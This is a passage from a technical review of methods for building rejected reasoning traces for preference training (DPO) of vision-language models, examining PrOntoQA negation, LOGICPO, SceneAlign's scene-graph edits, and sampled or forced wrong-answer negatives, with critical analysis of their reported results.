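The two traces that keep their answer come from reordering. One tests candidate B before candidate A, reversing the original order. This makes no difference to the argument, and every statement is still true. The other states that option D fits before giving one of the reasons. Neither contains a false step, so neither would be a same-answer negative in the sense used here, and training against the trace with reordered candidates would penalise a sound argument. Nine examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that an error usually carries through to the answer when a coherent continuation is requested.

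Qian and colleagues used the traces to test 21 models. They gave each model a puzzle with its corrupted trace and asked it to identify the first wrong step. The models also tried to solve the puzzles themselves.

| Model | Found the first error | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 62.3% | 26.9% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 58.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 37.7% |
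| o3 | 47.9% | 25.0% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 12.3% | 26.4% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of them solved about as many puzzles as they would have by guessing among four options, yet several found more than half of the errors. They may have spotted many of the errors from the text, for instance where a step contradicts an earlier one, without understanding the puzzle. Even o3, which wrote the corruptions, found fewer than half of them.

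The scores probably also depend on how each model tends to answer. Idefics2-8B found 17.5% of the errors overall but 47.4% of those in the logical category, which includes traces whose only mistake is in the final deduction. A model that tends to name the last step would show this pattern. Asking for an explanation first also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 57.0% to 35.9%. The test therefore gives a rough idea of how well a model could screen edited traces, and even the best-scoring model would mislocate or miss more than a third of the errors.

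### Random negation in PrOntoQA

Exact labels are easier to get when a program writes the problem. PrOntoQA is a text-only benchmark of generated problems about invented categories, such as vumpuses and brimpuses, so a model can't answer them using real-world knowledge. The generator also produces a correct proof for each problem. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) negated each statement in these proofs with probability one half, so they knew which statements were false without asking a person or a model to label them.

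These labels record whether a statement is true given the premises, not whether it follows from the lines before it. One corrupted proof starts with "Max is not a vumpus" and "Each vumpus is not a brimpus", both false. The next line, "Max is a brimpus", is labelled true, though those two lines don't support it. The proof ends with "Max is a numpus", "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden". The last line follows from the other two but is labelled false because numpuses aren't wooden in this problem.

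Kim and colleagues also negated the final statement half the time, so they didn't hold the answer fixed. Given the corrupted proofs, Qwen3-8B answered 54% of the questions correctly when the proofs applied three rules and 52% when they applied five. These accuracies are about what we would expect if the model mostly took its answer from the last line. A trained error finder then marked the statements it classified as false, and the team negated them to undo the corruption. Accuracy rose to 87% for three-rule proofs and 81% for five-rule proofs.

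Making same-answer negatives from PrOntoQA would only require negating one or more statements in a proof while leaving the last one unchanged. In a proof with 11 statements, each of the other 10 can be negated or kept, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 corrupted versions with the original conclusion. Most of them would probably contain a broken link, because each proof follows a single chain and negating a statement usually breaks it.

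The paper's main method for finding false statements, Veracity Search, uses the correct answer as a clue. It looks for the list of true/false labels v that maximises

$$R(v)=P_{\mathrm{LM}}(v, a^{*}\mid x,c)=P_{\mathrm{LM}}(v\mid x,c)\,P_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^{*}\mid x,c,v)$$

where a* is the correct answer and P_LM is the probability under a language model. The search changes one label at a time and tends to keep changes that raise R. Across four models, it labelled 91% to 96% of PrOntoQA statements correctly, compared with 51% to 68% when the models had to give all the labels directly.

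The second factor carries the information from the answer. If marking a step as false makes the correct answer more probable, the step is more likely to be false. An absorbed error should hardly change this factor, so the method would have to rely on the model's own judgement of the step. Scores based on continuations can miss absorbed errors in a similar way. Kim and colleagues didn't test these errors separately, so their good results on PrOntoQA may not carry over to them.

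### Preference training on logic tasks

In *LOGICPO*, Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) used the solver Prover9 to build preference pairs for training language models to translate short stories into formal logic. They started from FOLIO, an expert-written set of 1,004 problems whose answers are true, false or uncertain. For each story, three smaller models produced a total of 30 translations, and Prover9 worked out the answer that each one supports. A translation with the right answer could serve as the chosen response, and one that had a wrong answer or that Prover9 couldn't run could serve as the rejected response.

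The team first trained each model on correct translations, then applied either DPO or KTO, a related method that uses unpaired responses marked good or bad. The scores are from 204 held-out FOLIO problems.

| Model | Right answer before preference training | After DPO | After KTO | Syntax errors before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 57.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 13.2% → 4.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 58.4% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 10.5% → 7.8% |
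| Llama-3 8B | 54.3% | 51.0% | 55.2% | 11.5% → 19.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 49.7% | 35.0% | 50.9% | 15.5% → 43.8% |

DPO helped two models and hurt the other two, Llama and Gemma. For those two, the share of translations with a wrong answer fell, but the share that wouldn't run rose by more. So labels from an exact solver don't guarantee that DPO will work, even when they are used in the most straightforward way.

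A right answer from the solver also doesn't show that the translation is faithful to the story. Vishwanadha and colleagues checked 48 translations with right answers from the KTO-trained Phi model by hand and found six that mishandled "either-or". In one story, James either takes the database course or has a part-time job, but not both, while the translation allows both. If the question only depends on James doing at least one of them, the error doesn't change the answer. The chosen responses used in training passed the same right-answer filter, so some of them probably contain similar mistakes.

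"Uncertain" was the easiest answer to reach by accident, because dropping a premise or giving the same thing two names is often enough to produce it. A third of the original FOLIO problems have that answer, compared with 52% of the translations that passed the filter and went into the first stage of training. A correct answer of "uncertain" is therefore weak evidence that the steps behind it are sound.

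Wang, Jian and Yang (2024), in *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, changed the problem so that a different option became correct. Each question comes with a passage and four options. GPT-4 replaces the premises that support the correct option with ones that support another, keeps the unrelated premises and writes a new passage. GPT-4 then solves the new problem, and the team keeps the problem only if GPT-4 reaches the intended option. This is the same edit-and-recompute idea with a language model in place of the solver. On a sample of the new problems, people agreed with the intended answer 90% of the time, so some answers may be wrong or some questions unclear.

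No trace in the resulting pair is a negative, because each is correct for its own passage. Between the two passages, two options change status and two stay wrong. The training loss makes the model's internal representations of the analyses more alike for options that stay wrong than for options that change status:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(p_s,p_s')-\mathrm{sim}(p_d,p_d')}{\tau}\right)$$

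Here p_s and p_s′ are the analyses of an option that stays wrong, p_d and p_d′ are the analyses of an option that changes status, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss has a logistic form like DPO's, but it compares representations instead of response probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on the ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 benchmarks. Ordinary training on the new problems raised test accuracy by 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and the contrastive loss added another 1.2 to 1.9. For Mistral-7B on ReClor, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.6% and then to 71.2%. The contrastive stage also adds an epoch of training, which could explain part of its gain. Most of the improvement came from training on problems in which altered premises change the answer.

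*From Proof to Program* (2025) holds the answer fixed in DPO, for solutions that mix text with code. GPT-4.1 rewrote passages that follow a block of code so that they skipped intermediate steps or relied on the code's output. The team kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results, and used them as rejected responses and the originals as chosen ones. Both responses in every pair are therefore correct, but the rejected one explains less of the reasoning. It need not contain a false statement, so the pairs teach a preference for fuller explanation more than for truth.

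None of these three studies trains on false steps that a solver has checked for their effect on the answer. Their gains support using recomputed answers to build training data, but provide little evidence about same-answer negatives.

### Where a program can no longer check

Solver checks are exact for PrOntoQA because a program generated the premises. The solver is just as exact for FOLIO, but a model has to translate the story first and can make mistakes. Kim and colleagues had even less to check the reasoning against for GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. They had GPT-4.1 write reasoning that led to the known answer, assumed every step was true, and then corrupted some steps.

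One GSM8K problem asks how much Janet earns by selling her ducks' eggs. In the correct steps, she sells nine eggs at $2 each and earns $18. The corrupted trace has a price of $1 but still ends with $18. A program can catch this error by checking the multiplication. But a CommonsenseQA step such as "carrots are not commonly included as an ingredient in salads" contains nothing to calculate, so the label depends on the assumption that GPT-4.1's original statement was true.

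Open questions about natural photographs have no written premises. Suppose the question is whether a street looks safe to cross, and the trace mentions a parked van, wet asphalt and a distant cyclist. A solver has no complete list of what is in the photo and no agreed rule for turning those facts into an answer. If the editor moves the cyclist closer, sensible people could disagree about whether the answer must change. For questions with a clearer rule, such as how many cups are on a table, a scene graph that lists the objects, their attributes and their relations can serve as the premises.

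## Changing the scene description and reasoning again from it

A scene graph of the cups photo lists five cups and a table, gives each cup a colour and records that the cups stand on the table. In symbols,

$$G = (E, A, R)$$

where E is the set of entities, A is a set of attribute pairs such as (cup 4, blue), and R is a set of relations such as (cup 4, on, table). If a builder changes (cup 4, blue) to (cup 4, red), a program can recount the colours, find four red cups and one blue one, and confirm that the answer is still yes. The builder also doesn't have to patch the old trace sentence by sentence, because a model can write a new one from the altered graph.

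*SceneAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs for VLMs in this way. It lets the model that writes the new trace choose its own answer, rather than recomputing the answer or holding it fixed, so some rejected traces end in the right answer and others don't.

### From photo to preference pair

The photo questions come from A-OKVQA. For each one, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the image, the question and the correct answer, and returns a scene graph G⁺ of everything relevant to the question.
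2. The VLM receives the image, the graph, the question and the correct answer, and writes numbered steps and a conclusion. This is the chosen trace.
3. The team picks out Gᶜ, the part of the graph that the chosen trace mentions. The rest, P = G⁺ \ Gᶜ, becomes a pool of spare elements.
4. One of four operators alters Gᶜ, and the team reattaches the rest of the graph.
5. The VLM receives the altered graph and the question, but neither the image nor the correct answer, and writes a new trace. This is a candidate for rejection.
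6. The team discards candidates whose graphs are too close to the original or too far from it, and keeps three that differ from one another.
7. DPO trains the VLM on the resulting pairs for one epoch, with β set to 0.1.

According to the published algorithm, the model in training writes both traces. The paper's limitations section, however, says that GPT-based models generate the reasoning. The team later gave separate length statistics for traces from two Qwen models, which fits the algorithm. Even so, the negatives aren't quite on-policy, because the model writes them from a text description without seeing the photo.

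For a relation (e_i, r, e_j), an element x of Gᶜ and a spare element x′ from P, the four operators are:

$$\begin{aligned}
T_{\text{swap}}(e_i, r, e_j) &= (e_j, r, e_i)\\
T_{\text{replace}}(x) &= x'\\
T_{\text{shorten}}(G^c) &= G^c \setminus \{x\}\\
T_{\text{overthink}}(G^c) &= G^c \cup \{x'\}
\end{aligned}$$

*Swap* exchanges subject and object, to imitate a model that confuses who does what to whom. *Replace* substitutes another object from the same scene for one that matters, *shorten* deletes something the reasoning needs, and *overthink* adds an unnecessary detail.

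Only swap and replace can put a false statement into the graph, and swap doesn't always do so. If the relation is "next to", "the motorcycle is next to the man" is as true as the original. Deletion leaves only true statements, and the detail that overthink adds is also true because it comes from the same photo. A trace written from a graph with no false statements can still contain a false step, because the model may fill a gap with a bad guess, but the edit doesn't guarantee one.

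To compare an altered graph G⁻ with the original, the team computes their Jaccard overlap, the share of elements that the two have in common:

$$J(G^-, G^+) = \frac{|U(G^-) \cap U(G^+)|}{|U(G^-) \cup U(G^+)|}$$

U(G) contains G's attribute pairs and the pairs of entities that a relation connects. The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, and the team keeps graphs with an overlap between 0.3 and 0.7. Because U leaves out relation names, changing "man on skateboard" to "man holding skateboard" doesn't affect the overlap.

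The last selection step turns each remaining trace into a vector z that represents its text. It then picks the set of three traces whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

$$\tilde{I} = \arg\max_{|I| = 3}\ \min_{i \neq j \in I} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2$$

This prevents the three rejected traces from being near-copies of each other.

### The motorcycle example

Wang and colleagues print one example in full. The photo shows a man on the ground beside a motorcycle, and the question asks what he is most likely doing with the motorcycle. The correct answer is inspecting or diagnosing it. The chosen trace describes the man next to the motorcycle, several people gathered around, and one of them holding a paper that may be a manual. Its conclusion is that he is inspecting or repairing the motorcycle.

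| Operator | Change to the graph | What the new trace concludes | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The motorcycle looks at the man, instead of the reverse | He is sitting and reading the paper | No |
| Replace | The man holds a window instead of a paper | He is handling or examining the window | No |
| Shorten | The man and all his relations disappear | He is riding the motorcycle | No |
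| Overthink | A building behind the motorcycle joins the part the trace uses | He is inspecting or diagnosing the motorcycle | Yes |

Three of the four edits lead to a different answer. The paper doesn't report how often this happens in the full training set, and one example isn't enough to estimate the rate. But nothing in the procedure favours the right answer, since the model isn't given it when writing the rejected trace.

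The trace that keeps the right answer isn't a clear same-answer negative either. Its edit adds only the building, which is in the image. The trace then speculates that the building might belong to a service or maintenance facility, which is weak reasoning but supports the correct conclusion. Training against this trace may teach the model not to pad its reasoning with background details, which could be useful but is different from teaching it to describe the image truthfully.

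The original graph may contain a mistake. It has a single "man", who crouches on the ground, looks at the motorcycle and holds the paper, but the chosen trace mentions several people, and the article's discussion of the example suggests that one of the bystanders holds the paper. GPT-4o seems to have merged two people into one. It could correct this when it wrote the chosen trace, because it had the photo, but the swap and overthink traces both have the man on the ground holding the paper. If that is wrong, the overthink trace does contain a false step, though not one the operator introduced.

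Wang and colleagues checked 150 graphs by hand and report that every one captured all the entities and relations relevant to its question. A reviewer of their paper called this result unusually strong for photographs of open scenes and pointed out that GPT-4o had already seen the correct answer, which influences what counts as relevant. The reported check covered only the original graphs, and nobody seems to have checked whether the altered facts were false or whether the rejected traces used them.

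Two of the rejected traces are also so strange that a reader can tell they are wrong without seeing the photo. One describes a motorcycle looking at a man, and the other describes a man holding "a white window". Wang and colleagues criticise word-level edits for producing nonsense such as a man arguing with a tree, but swapping or replacing graph elements at random can do the same. The shorten trace reads naturally, but it concludes that the man is riding, which is the same wrong answer the paper uses to illustrate the older method of writing reasoning toward a wrong answer.

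The answer in the replace trace did not have to change, because a man who holds a window while crouching beside a motorcycle could still be inspecting it. Once the man is gone from the graph, the answer "riding" is a guess based on what people usually do with motorcycles.

### A mismatch in the overlap filter

The published filter should have discarded all four traces, because their printed graphs overlap with the original by more than the limit of 0.7. The original has 7 attribute pairs and 6 connected pairs of entities, so U(G⁺) has 13 elements. Swapping one relation leaves 12 shared elements out of 14, an overlap of 0.86. The overlap is 0.73 for replace and 0.77 for shorten. It is 1 for every overthink edit, because the added detail comes from the part of the graph that the team then reattaches.

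The numbers fit if the team compared only the altered part of the graph with the full original. The overlaps are then 0.50 for swap, 0.40 for replace, 0.38 for shorten and 0.69 for overthink, all within the limits. The printed traces also suggest this, since the swap, replace and shorten traces don't mention the building or the car in the background, and the overthink trace mentions only the building that the edit added. Alternatively, the example may be an illustration that never went through the filter.

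The difference matters for reproducing the method. If the published formula is right, the filter removes every overthink trace. If the model sees only the altered part, the rejected trace comes from a scene description that is both shorter and changed. The unaltered part alone would also pass the filter, with an overlap of 8/13, or 0.62, so the filter would mostly measure how much of the scene the chosen trace had mentioned.

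### How much the rejected traces add

Wang and colleagues trained five VLMs and compared three versions of each: the original model, one fine-tuned on the chosen traces alone, and one trained with DPO on the pairs. The largest gains were on HallusionBench, which has only yes/no questions and edits many of its images so that the usual answer is wrong.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on chosen traces | DPO on pairs | DPO minus fine-tuning |
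|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.28% | 53.28% | 58.25% | 4.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.65% | 62.10% | 65.35% | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.31% | 60.34% | 62.88% | 2.54 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.58% | 57.84% | 61.72% | 3.88 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 26.81% | 39.35% | 46.89% | 7.54 |

The paper highlights a gain of 23.97 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone gives 19 of those points. DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected traces scores about 5 points higher. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the published algorithm starts DPO from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, so the two versions differ in training loss as well as data.

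The starting score of 34.28% is also suspiciously low for yes/no questions. In *HallusionBench* (2023), random answers scored 45.96%. A model can score much lower if it is systematically misled, or if it answers unclearly, since the benchmark counts unclear answers about an image as wrong. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with LMMs-Eval, a separate evaluation toolkit that may treat such answers differently. Still, some of the early gain could come from learning to state a clear conclusion, as every trace in the training set does.

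LLaVA-Next-8B has the largest difference between DPO and fine-tuning, but it starts far below the random score and ends only about a point above it. For the three models that started above the random score, the difference is between 2.5 and 3.9 points, which is a better estimate of what the rejected traces add on this benchmark. Sampling error on a single score is around 1.5 points for a benchmark this size, and the paper gives one score per setting without repeated runs. DPO scores higher than fine-tuning on all five models, which is more convincing than any one of the differences.

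Two stricter scores also improved. The first gives credit for an image only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The second gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first score rose from 28.15% after fine-tuning to 34.59% after DPO, and the second rose from 28.36% to 33.64%. Random answers score 18.21% and 15.60%, so clearer answers alone can't explain the model's gain.

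The pairs helped less on the other benchmarks. Averaged over the five models, DPO beat fine-tuning by 1.8 points on SEED-Bench, 1.4 on EMMA, 1.1 on MMMU, 1.0 on MME-RealWorld, 0.9 on ScienceQA and 0.2 on GQA. The GQA result is the most surprising, because Wang and colleagues chose that benchmark to test whether models identify objects and the relations between them, which models should learn from the edited graphs. Three of the five models had the same GQA score after DPO as after fine-tuning, and the other two gained 0.4 points. That gain would be two questions if the test had 500, which would fit the paper's GQA scores all being multiples of 0.2.

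There were also small losses. InternVL3-8B ended slightly below its original score on ScienceQA and MMMU, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on GQA.

### Comparison with two earlier methods

The team also tested pairs built by LLaVA-Reasoner and AoT on LLaVA-Next-8B. LLaVA-Reasoner sorts traces by their final answers, while AoT gives a model the answers and prompts it to produce the reasoning.

| Training | HallusionBench | EMMA | MMMU | ScienceQA | MME-RealWorld | SEED-Bench | GQA |
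|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.81 | 15.75 | 40.67 | 80.12 | 37.26 | 57.58 | 73.00 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen traces | 39.35 | 17.00 | 41.20 | 81.99 | 38.95 | 57.71 | 73.00 |
| LLaVA-Reasoner | 41.85 | 14.00 | 42.44 | 81.10 | 37.68 | 58.12 | 72.80 |
| AoT | 41.64 | 16.75 | 40.89 | 81.25 | 37.68 | 57.58 | 73.00 |
| SceneAlign | 46.89 | 19.50 | 42.85 | 83.25 | 39.42 | 59.80 | 73.40 |

SceneAlign did best on all seven benchmarks. It beat LLaVA-Reasoner by 5.5 points on EMMA but by only 0.41 on MMMU. Both earlier methods did worse than plain fine-tuning on EMMA, ScienceQA and MME-RealWorld. Fine-tuning used the same chosen traces as SceneAlign, so those traces may account for part of SceneAlign's lead. The comparison can't separate the effect of their quality from that of the rejected traces, and it covers only one model, the weakest of the five on HallusionBench.

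A more informative test would give every method the same chosen traces and vary only the source of the rejected traces. One reviewer asked how scene graphs compare with image captions, which a builder could also edit before generating a new trace. Wang and colleagues replied that graphs allow more precise edits and that captions were outside the paper's scope, so there is no evidence yet that the graph format is necessary.

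### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each operator contributes, the team removed them one at a time for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | HallusionBench | EMMA | MMMU | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four operators | 58.25 | 23.25 | 50.70 | 85.10 |
| Without swap | 57.52 | 19.25 | 47.60 | 83.55 |
| Without replace | 57.20 | 19.00 | 49.65 | 83.70 |
| Without shorten | 58.04 | 23.25 | 48.85 | 84.00 |
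| Without overthink | 57.75 | 20.75 | 47.90 | 83.45 |

Removing any single operator lowers the HallusionBench score by at most about one point. On EMMA, removing swap or replace lowers the score by around four points, to below the original model's 20.00, while removing shorten has no effect. Swap and replace are the two operators that can introduce false facts, which fits the idea that false facts make useful negatives. But removing overthink causes the largest drop on ScienceQA and the second-largest on MMMU, although its edits add only true facts. Part of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging irrelevant reasoning, unless these differences are noise. The overthink result is also further evidence that the filter doesn't work as published, because overthink couldn't affect training if its traces never passed the filter.

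When only one type of graph element was edited, HallusionBench scores were 56.62% for relations, 55.84% for entities and 55.42% for attributes. All three beat fine-tuning on the chosen traces (53.28%). Wang and colleagues conclude that relations matter most, but editing entities gave better results on EMMA and ScienceQA, so the ranking depends on the benchmark.

The experiments on choosing negatives used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On HallusionBench, its scores were:

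- 57.31% for the original model
- 58.15% with randomly chosen negatives
- 60.34% with fine-tuning on the chosen traces and no negatives
- 62.15% with three diverse negatives but no overlap filter
- 62.88% with the full method

Training with randomly chosen negatives did worse than fine-tuning without negatives. The overlap filter added only 0.73 points on this benchmark, compared with 1.78 on MMMU and 1.52 on SEED-Bench. Most of the improvement over random choice came before the filter was applied, apparently from selecting traces that differ from one another.

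The number of negatives per question also mattered. With one, the score was 58.15%, again below plain fine-tuning. It rose to 61.83% with two and 62.88% with three, and a fourth made no difference. More negatives mean more pairs, and so more training steps in the single epoch, so variety may not be the only reason for the gain. An experiment with one negative and three epochs would help separate the two explanations.

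The team chose the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 after varying each on MMMU and SEED-Bench. MMMU scores differed by only about one point across the settings. If the team picked the limits that scored best in those tests, the main results on the same two benchmarks are slightly optimistic.

None of the experiments separates rejected traces that keep the right answer from those that change it, so the published results don't show whether the model learned from false steps, wrong answers or both. A builder could easily test this with the data by sorting the rejected traces by final answer and training separate models on equal numbers of each kind.

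### Whether the reasoning became more faithful

Wang and colleagues claim better "reasoning faithfulness" in their abstract, but all their main tables report final-answer scores. A reviewer pointed this out and asked for a direct test, so the team had GPT-4o rate every reasoning step of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the A-OKVQA test set from 0 to 5 for how well visible evidence supported it. The average was 1.997 for the original model, 2.215 after fine-tuning and 2.832 after DPO.

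On this measure, the pairs account for 0.617 of the 0.835 gain, or about three quarters. On HallusionBench, they account for only about a fifth of the same model's gain. This is the best evidence that the rejected traces add something that good examples alone don't, and it is about the reasoning steps rather than the answers.

This evidence is still limited. The judge was GPT-4o, which had also extracted the graphs behind the training data, so the trained model may have learned to mention what GPT-4o tends to notice. The reply reports no human check of the ratings, and the test questions come from the same dataset as the training questions. The final average is well below the maximum, so many steps presumably still lacked support. The test covers only visual faithfulness, so it provides no evidence about causal faithfulness.

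The area chair asked the team to add the test to the paper. Wang and colleagues published the paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, and the abstract of that version makes the same claim about faithfulness as before.

How the team made its pairs allows another explanation. The chosen trace comes from a model that was given the photo and the correct answer, while the rejected trace comes from a model that was given neither. The two can therefore differ in confidence, detail and accuracy even where the graph edit has no effect. DPO may teach the model to prefer reasoning written with access to the photo and the answer, regardless of which facts the edit changed.

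Wang and colleagues told a reviewer that they withheld the photo because, in early trials with it, the model often softened or corrected the inserted error. They gave no figures. That is a good reason to withhold the photo, but the experiment then needs a control in which rejected traces are written from the unaltered graph, also without the photo or the answer. If those traces worked as well as those from the edited graph, the edits would be unnecessary.

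Another reviewer worried that including the correct answer in the prompts contaminates the training data. The team replied that every baseline uses the same answers and that the model never receives them at test time. This rules out a simple leak, and the fine-tuned version also benefits from the same answer-guided traces. But the chosen and rejected traces still differ, and that difference affects only DPO.

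The paper and the replies also differ on the model's input during training. The paper defines it as the image, the question and the original graph, but according to the replies, the model never receives a graph in training or testing. If the graph were in the input, the model could recognise a rejected trace by comparing it with the graph, without using the image. The area chair told the team to clarify the point after two reviewers misunderstood it.

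One reviewer also suspected that the model might learn to prefer shorter or longer traces. In reply, the team measured 80 traces per operator and found that the average length for each of the four operators was between about 950 and 1,010 characters. The rejected traces are therefore similar in length across operators, but the team gave no figures for the chosen traces in its reply, so readers can't tell whether chosen and rejected traces differ in length.

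### Other work with scene graphs

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of SceneAlign so far. Two later or parallel projects use similar graphs for other purposes.

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) starts from the reasoning text instead of the photo. GPT-4o breaks an existing trace into entities, relations and attributes, then alters them to contradict the image while keeping them as plausible as possible in context. This tests whether a model continues from the false text or recovers, and a judge model sorts the results into four categories, from contamination by the false context to a collapse of the reasoning. The altered traces aren't used for training, but this way of choosing errors would suit training data because a search for plausible alternatives is less likely to produce implausible errors such as a man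 holding a white window.

*Scene Graph Thinking*, presented at ICML 2026, makes the graph part of the model's reasoning. An automated pipeline turns image–text data into scene graphs and reasoning examples. The model learns first from these examples and then from rewards, and the paper reports improvements across eight benchmarks. The method teaches a new form of reasoning and doesn't rely on corrupted traces, so its results support using scene graphs in training but provide little evidence about negatives made from them.

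## Other sources of negatives: sampled mistakes, forced wrong answers and small text edits

A builder can get faulty traces without a scene graph, either by collecting the many mistakes the model makes during training or by prompting a language model to argue for a wrong answer. Both methods take less work than careful editing, but few of the resulting traces keep the right answer.

### Mistakes sampled from the model

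In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built LLaVA-Reasoner, which SceneAlign later outscored. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter VLM on 193,000 reasoning traces from GPT-4o, then sampled 32 responses per question from the fine-tuned model. For questions that the model got right between 25% and 85% of the time, they randomly paired responses that had the right answer (chosen) with responses that had a wrong one (rejected), using up to three pairs per question.

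Every rejected trace is therefore a wrong-answer negative, and it is on-policy because it comes from the model that DPO then trains. Nobody checked the steps, so traces that reach the right answer despite errors in their steps can end up on the chosen side.

The 64,800 pairs raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 74.4% to 75.3%, while an existing set of 80,000 pairs aimed at reducing hallucination raised it to 74.6%.

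Answer labels do carry some information about steps. The team compared the probability of each token before and after DPO, and in one chart example the training had made it much less likely that the model would write "Beef" for a bar labelled "Lamb". Misreadings of that sort probably turn up more often in traces with wrong answers, so the labels catch them. (The example is one that the team picked.)

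The team found that cutting responses to 90 tokens before DPO helped. GPT-4o's traces were most often around 100 tokens long, with the answer at the end, so the cut may have removed the answer from many responses. Where both responses in a pair lost their answers, DPO would have compared only their reasoning, even though the answers had determined which response was chosen.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

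A model can also rate its own traces, which makes it possible to reject a trace without a wrong answer. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning*, did this for simulated household robots. Given an instruction, the current image and the actions so far, a VLM samples several traces that each end in a next action. It then scores the traces for coherence and for how well they use the image. The trace with the highest score is the chosen one. The rejected trace is one of three kinds:

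- good reasoning that leads to a different action
- poor reasoning that leads to a different action
- poor reasoning that leads to the same action

The last kind keeps the outcome fixed, but it doesn't quite match the definition of a same-answer negative. The method doesn't check that the shared action is correct, and when several traces tie for the top score, it picks the one with the most common action. A trace also counts as "poor" only because the model gave it a low score, so it may be vague or ignore the image without containing a false step.

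The paper includes these pairs to stop the model from improving its reasoning without regard to whether the decision is valid. That rationale seems wrong, because a pair with the same action on both sides contains no information about which action is valid. It can instead teach the model to prefer whatever reasoning the model itself rates highly.

In a test on 218 tasks, using the three kinds of negatives raised the average success rate from 11.73% to 13.65%, a difference of about four or five tasks. The test used all three kinds together, so the share of the gain from the same-action pairs is unknown.

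Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough*, combine the two signals in one score. Their method, Path-Select Optimization (PSO), starts with reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and correct formatting. It then samples eight traces per question and gives trace i the score

$$R_i = \lambda R_t + (1-\lambda) R_o$$

Here R_t is the model's own rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and R_o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constant λ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the reasoning rating. DPO takes the highest-scoring trace as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The method also keeps a store of traces that score below a threshold τ, which the paper calls a negative replay memory.

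By this formula, the rejected trace can have the right answer. That happens whenever all eight traces are right and their reasoning scores differ. If the model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and the samples are independent, all eight will be right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If some traces are wrong, a right one with reasoning score r can still rank below a wrong one with score w, but only if

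$$\lambda (w - r) > 1 - \lambda$$

This is impossible when λ is one half or less, because w − r is at most 1.

Right-answer traces always score at least 1 − λ, so they can enter the memory only if τ is higher than that. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, the memory would store a right-answer trace if its reasoning scored below 0.2, but with τ = 0.4 it would store no right-answer traces.

When a question comes up again, the algorithm adds the stored traces, which the paper calls "hard negatives", to the prompt so that the model can see its past failures. DPO then compares the model's new traces with each other, and the stored traces are never used as the rejected side of a pair.

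Adding PSO to supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.8% on MathVista and from 45.8% to 47.6% on MathVerse. Those gains combine the effects of all kinds of rejected traces and of the memory. Self-scoring is also a weak test of visual faithfulness, since a model that mistakes a shadow for a fourth cup will probably repeat the error when it rates the trace.

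### Reasoning toward a wrong answer

Sampling doesn't let a builder control the answer, but Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) do so in *From Answers to Rationales* by telling the model what to conclude. In their framework, SMART, they give the model a multiple-choice question and one of its options, tell it that the option is correct, and ask it to explain why in a few steps. The true option produces the chosen trace, and a random wrong option produces the rejected one. For the rejected trace, they also degrade the image with noise, flips and missing regions. A filter then discards any trace whose last step doesn't contain the assigned option.

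So SMART fixes the rejected trace's answer to a wrong one. In the paper's example of how this affects the reasoning, two lines cross at a point A and form a pair of similar triangles, and the question asks for the length of AB. The correct trace sets up the ratio 2/AB = 1.5/3 and gets 4.

For the wrong trace, the model had to justify the answer 5. It set up an incorrect ratio, then treated two sides of a triangle as adding up to the third. This gave 3.5 × 3/2, which it miscalculated as 5.5 instead of 5.25. It ended the trace by writing that 5.5 "matches choice (D) 5".

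Tan and colleagues describe the later steps of this trace as convincing, but the last one clearly doesn't follow from the steps before it. The filter can't catch this, because the option does appear in the last step. Editors who have to keep a right answer risk making the same mistake.

The team compared forced negatives with ones the model produced when it answered step by step and got the question wrong. Both kinds have wrong answers. The scores are for Qwen2-VL-7B after one round of training.

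| Chosen trace | Rejected trace | MathVista | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Answered freely | Answered freely | 63.3 | 61.1 |
| Answered freely | Told a wrong answer | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| Told the right answer | Answered freely | 64.1 | 63.3 |
| Told the right answer | Told a wrong answer | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| Bare right answer | Bare wrong answer | 62.9 | 45.8 |

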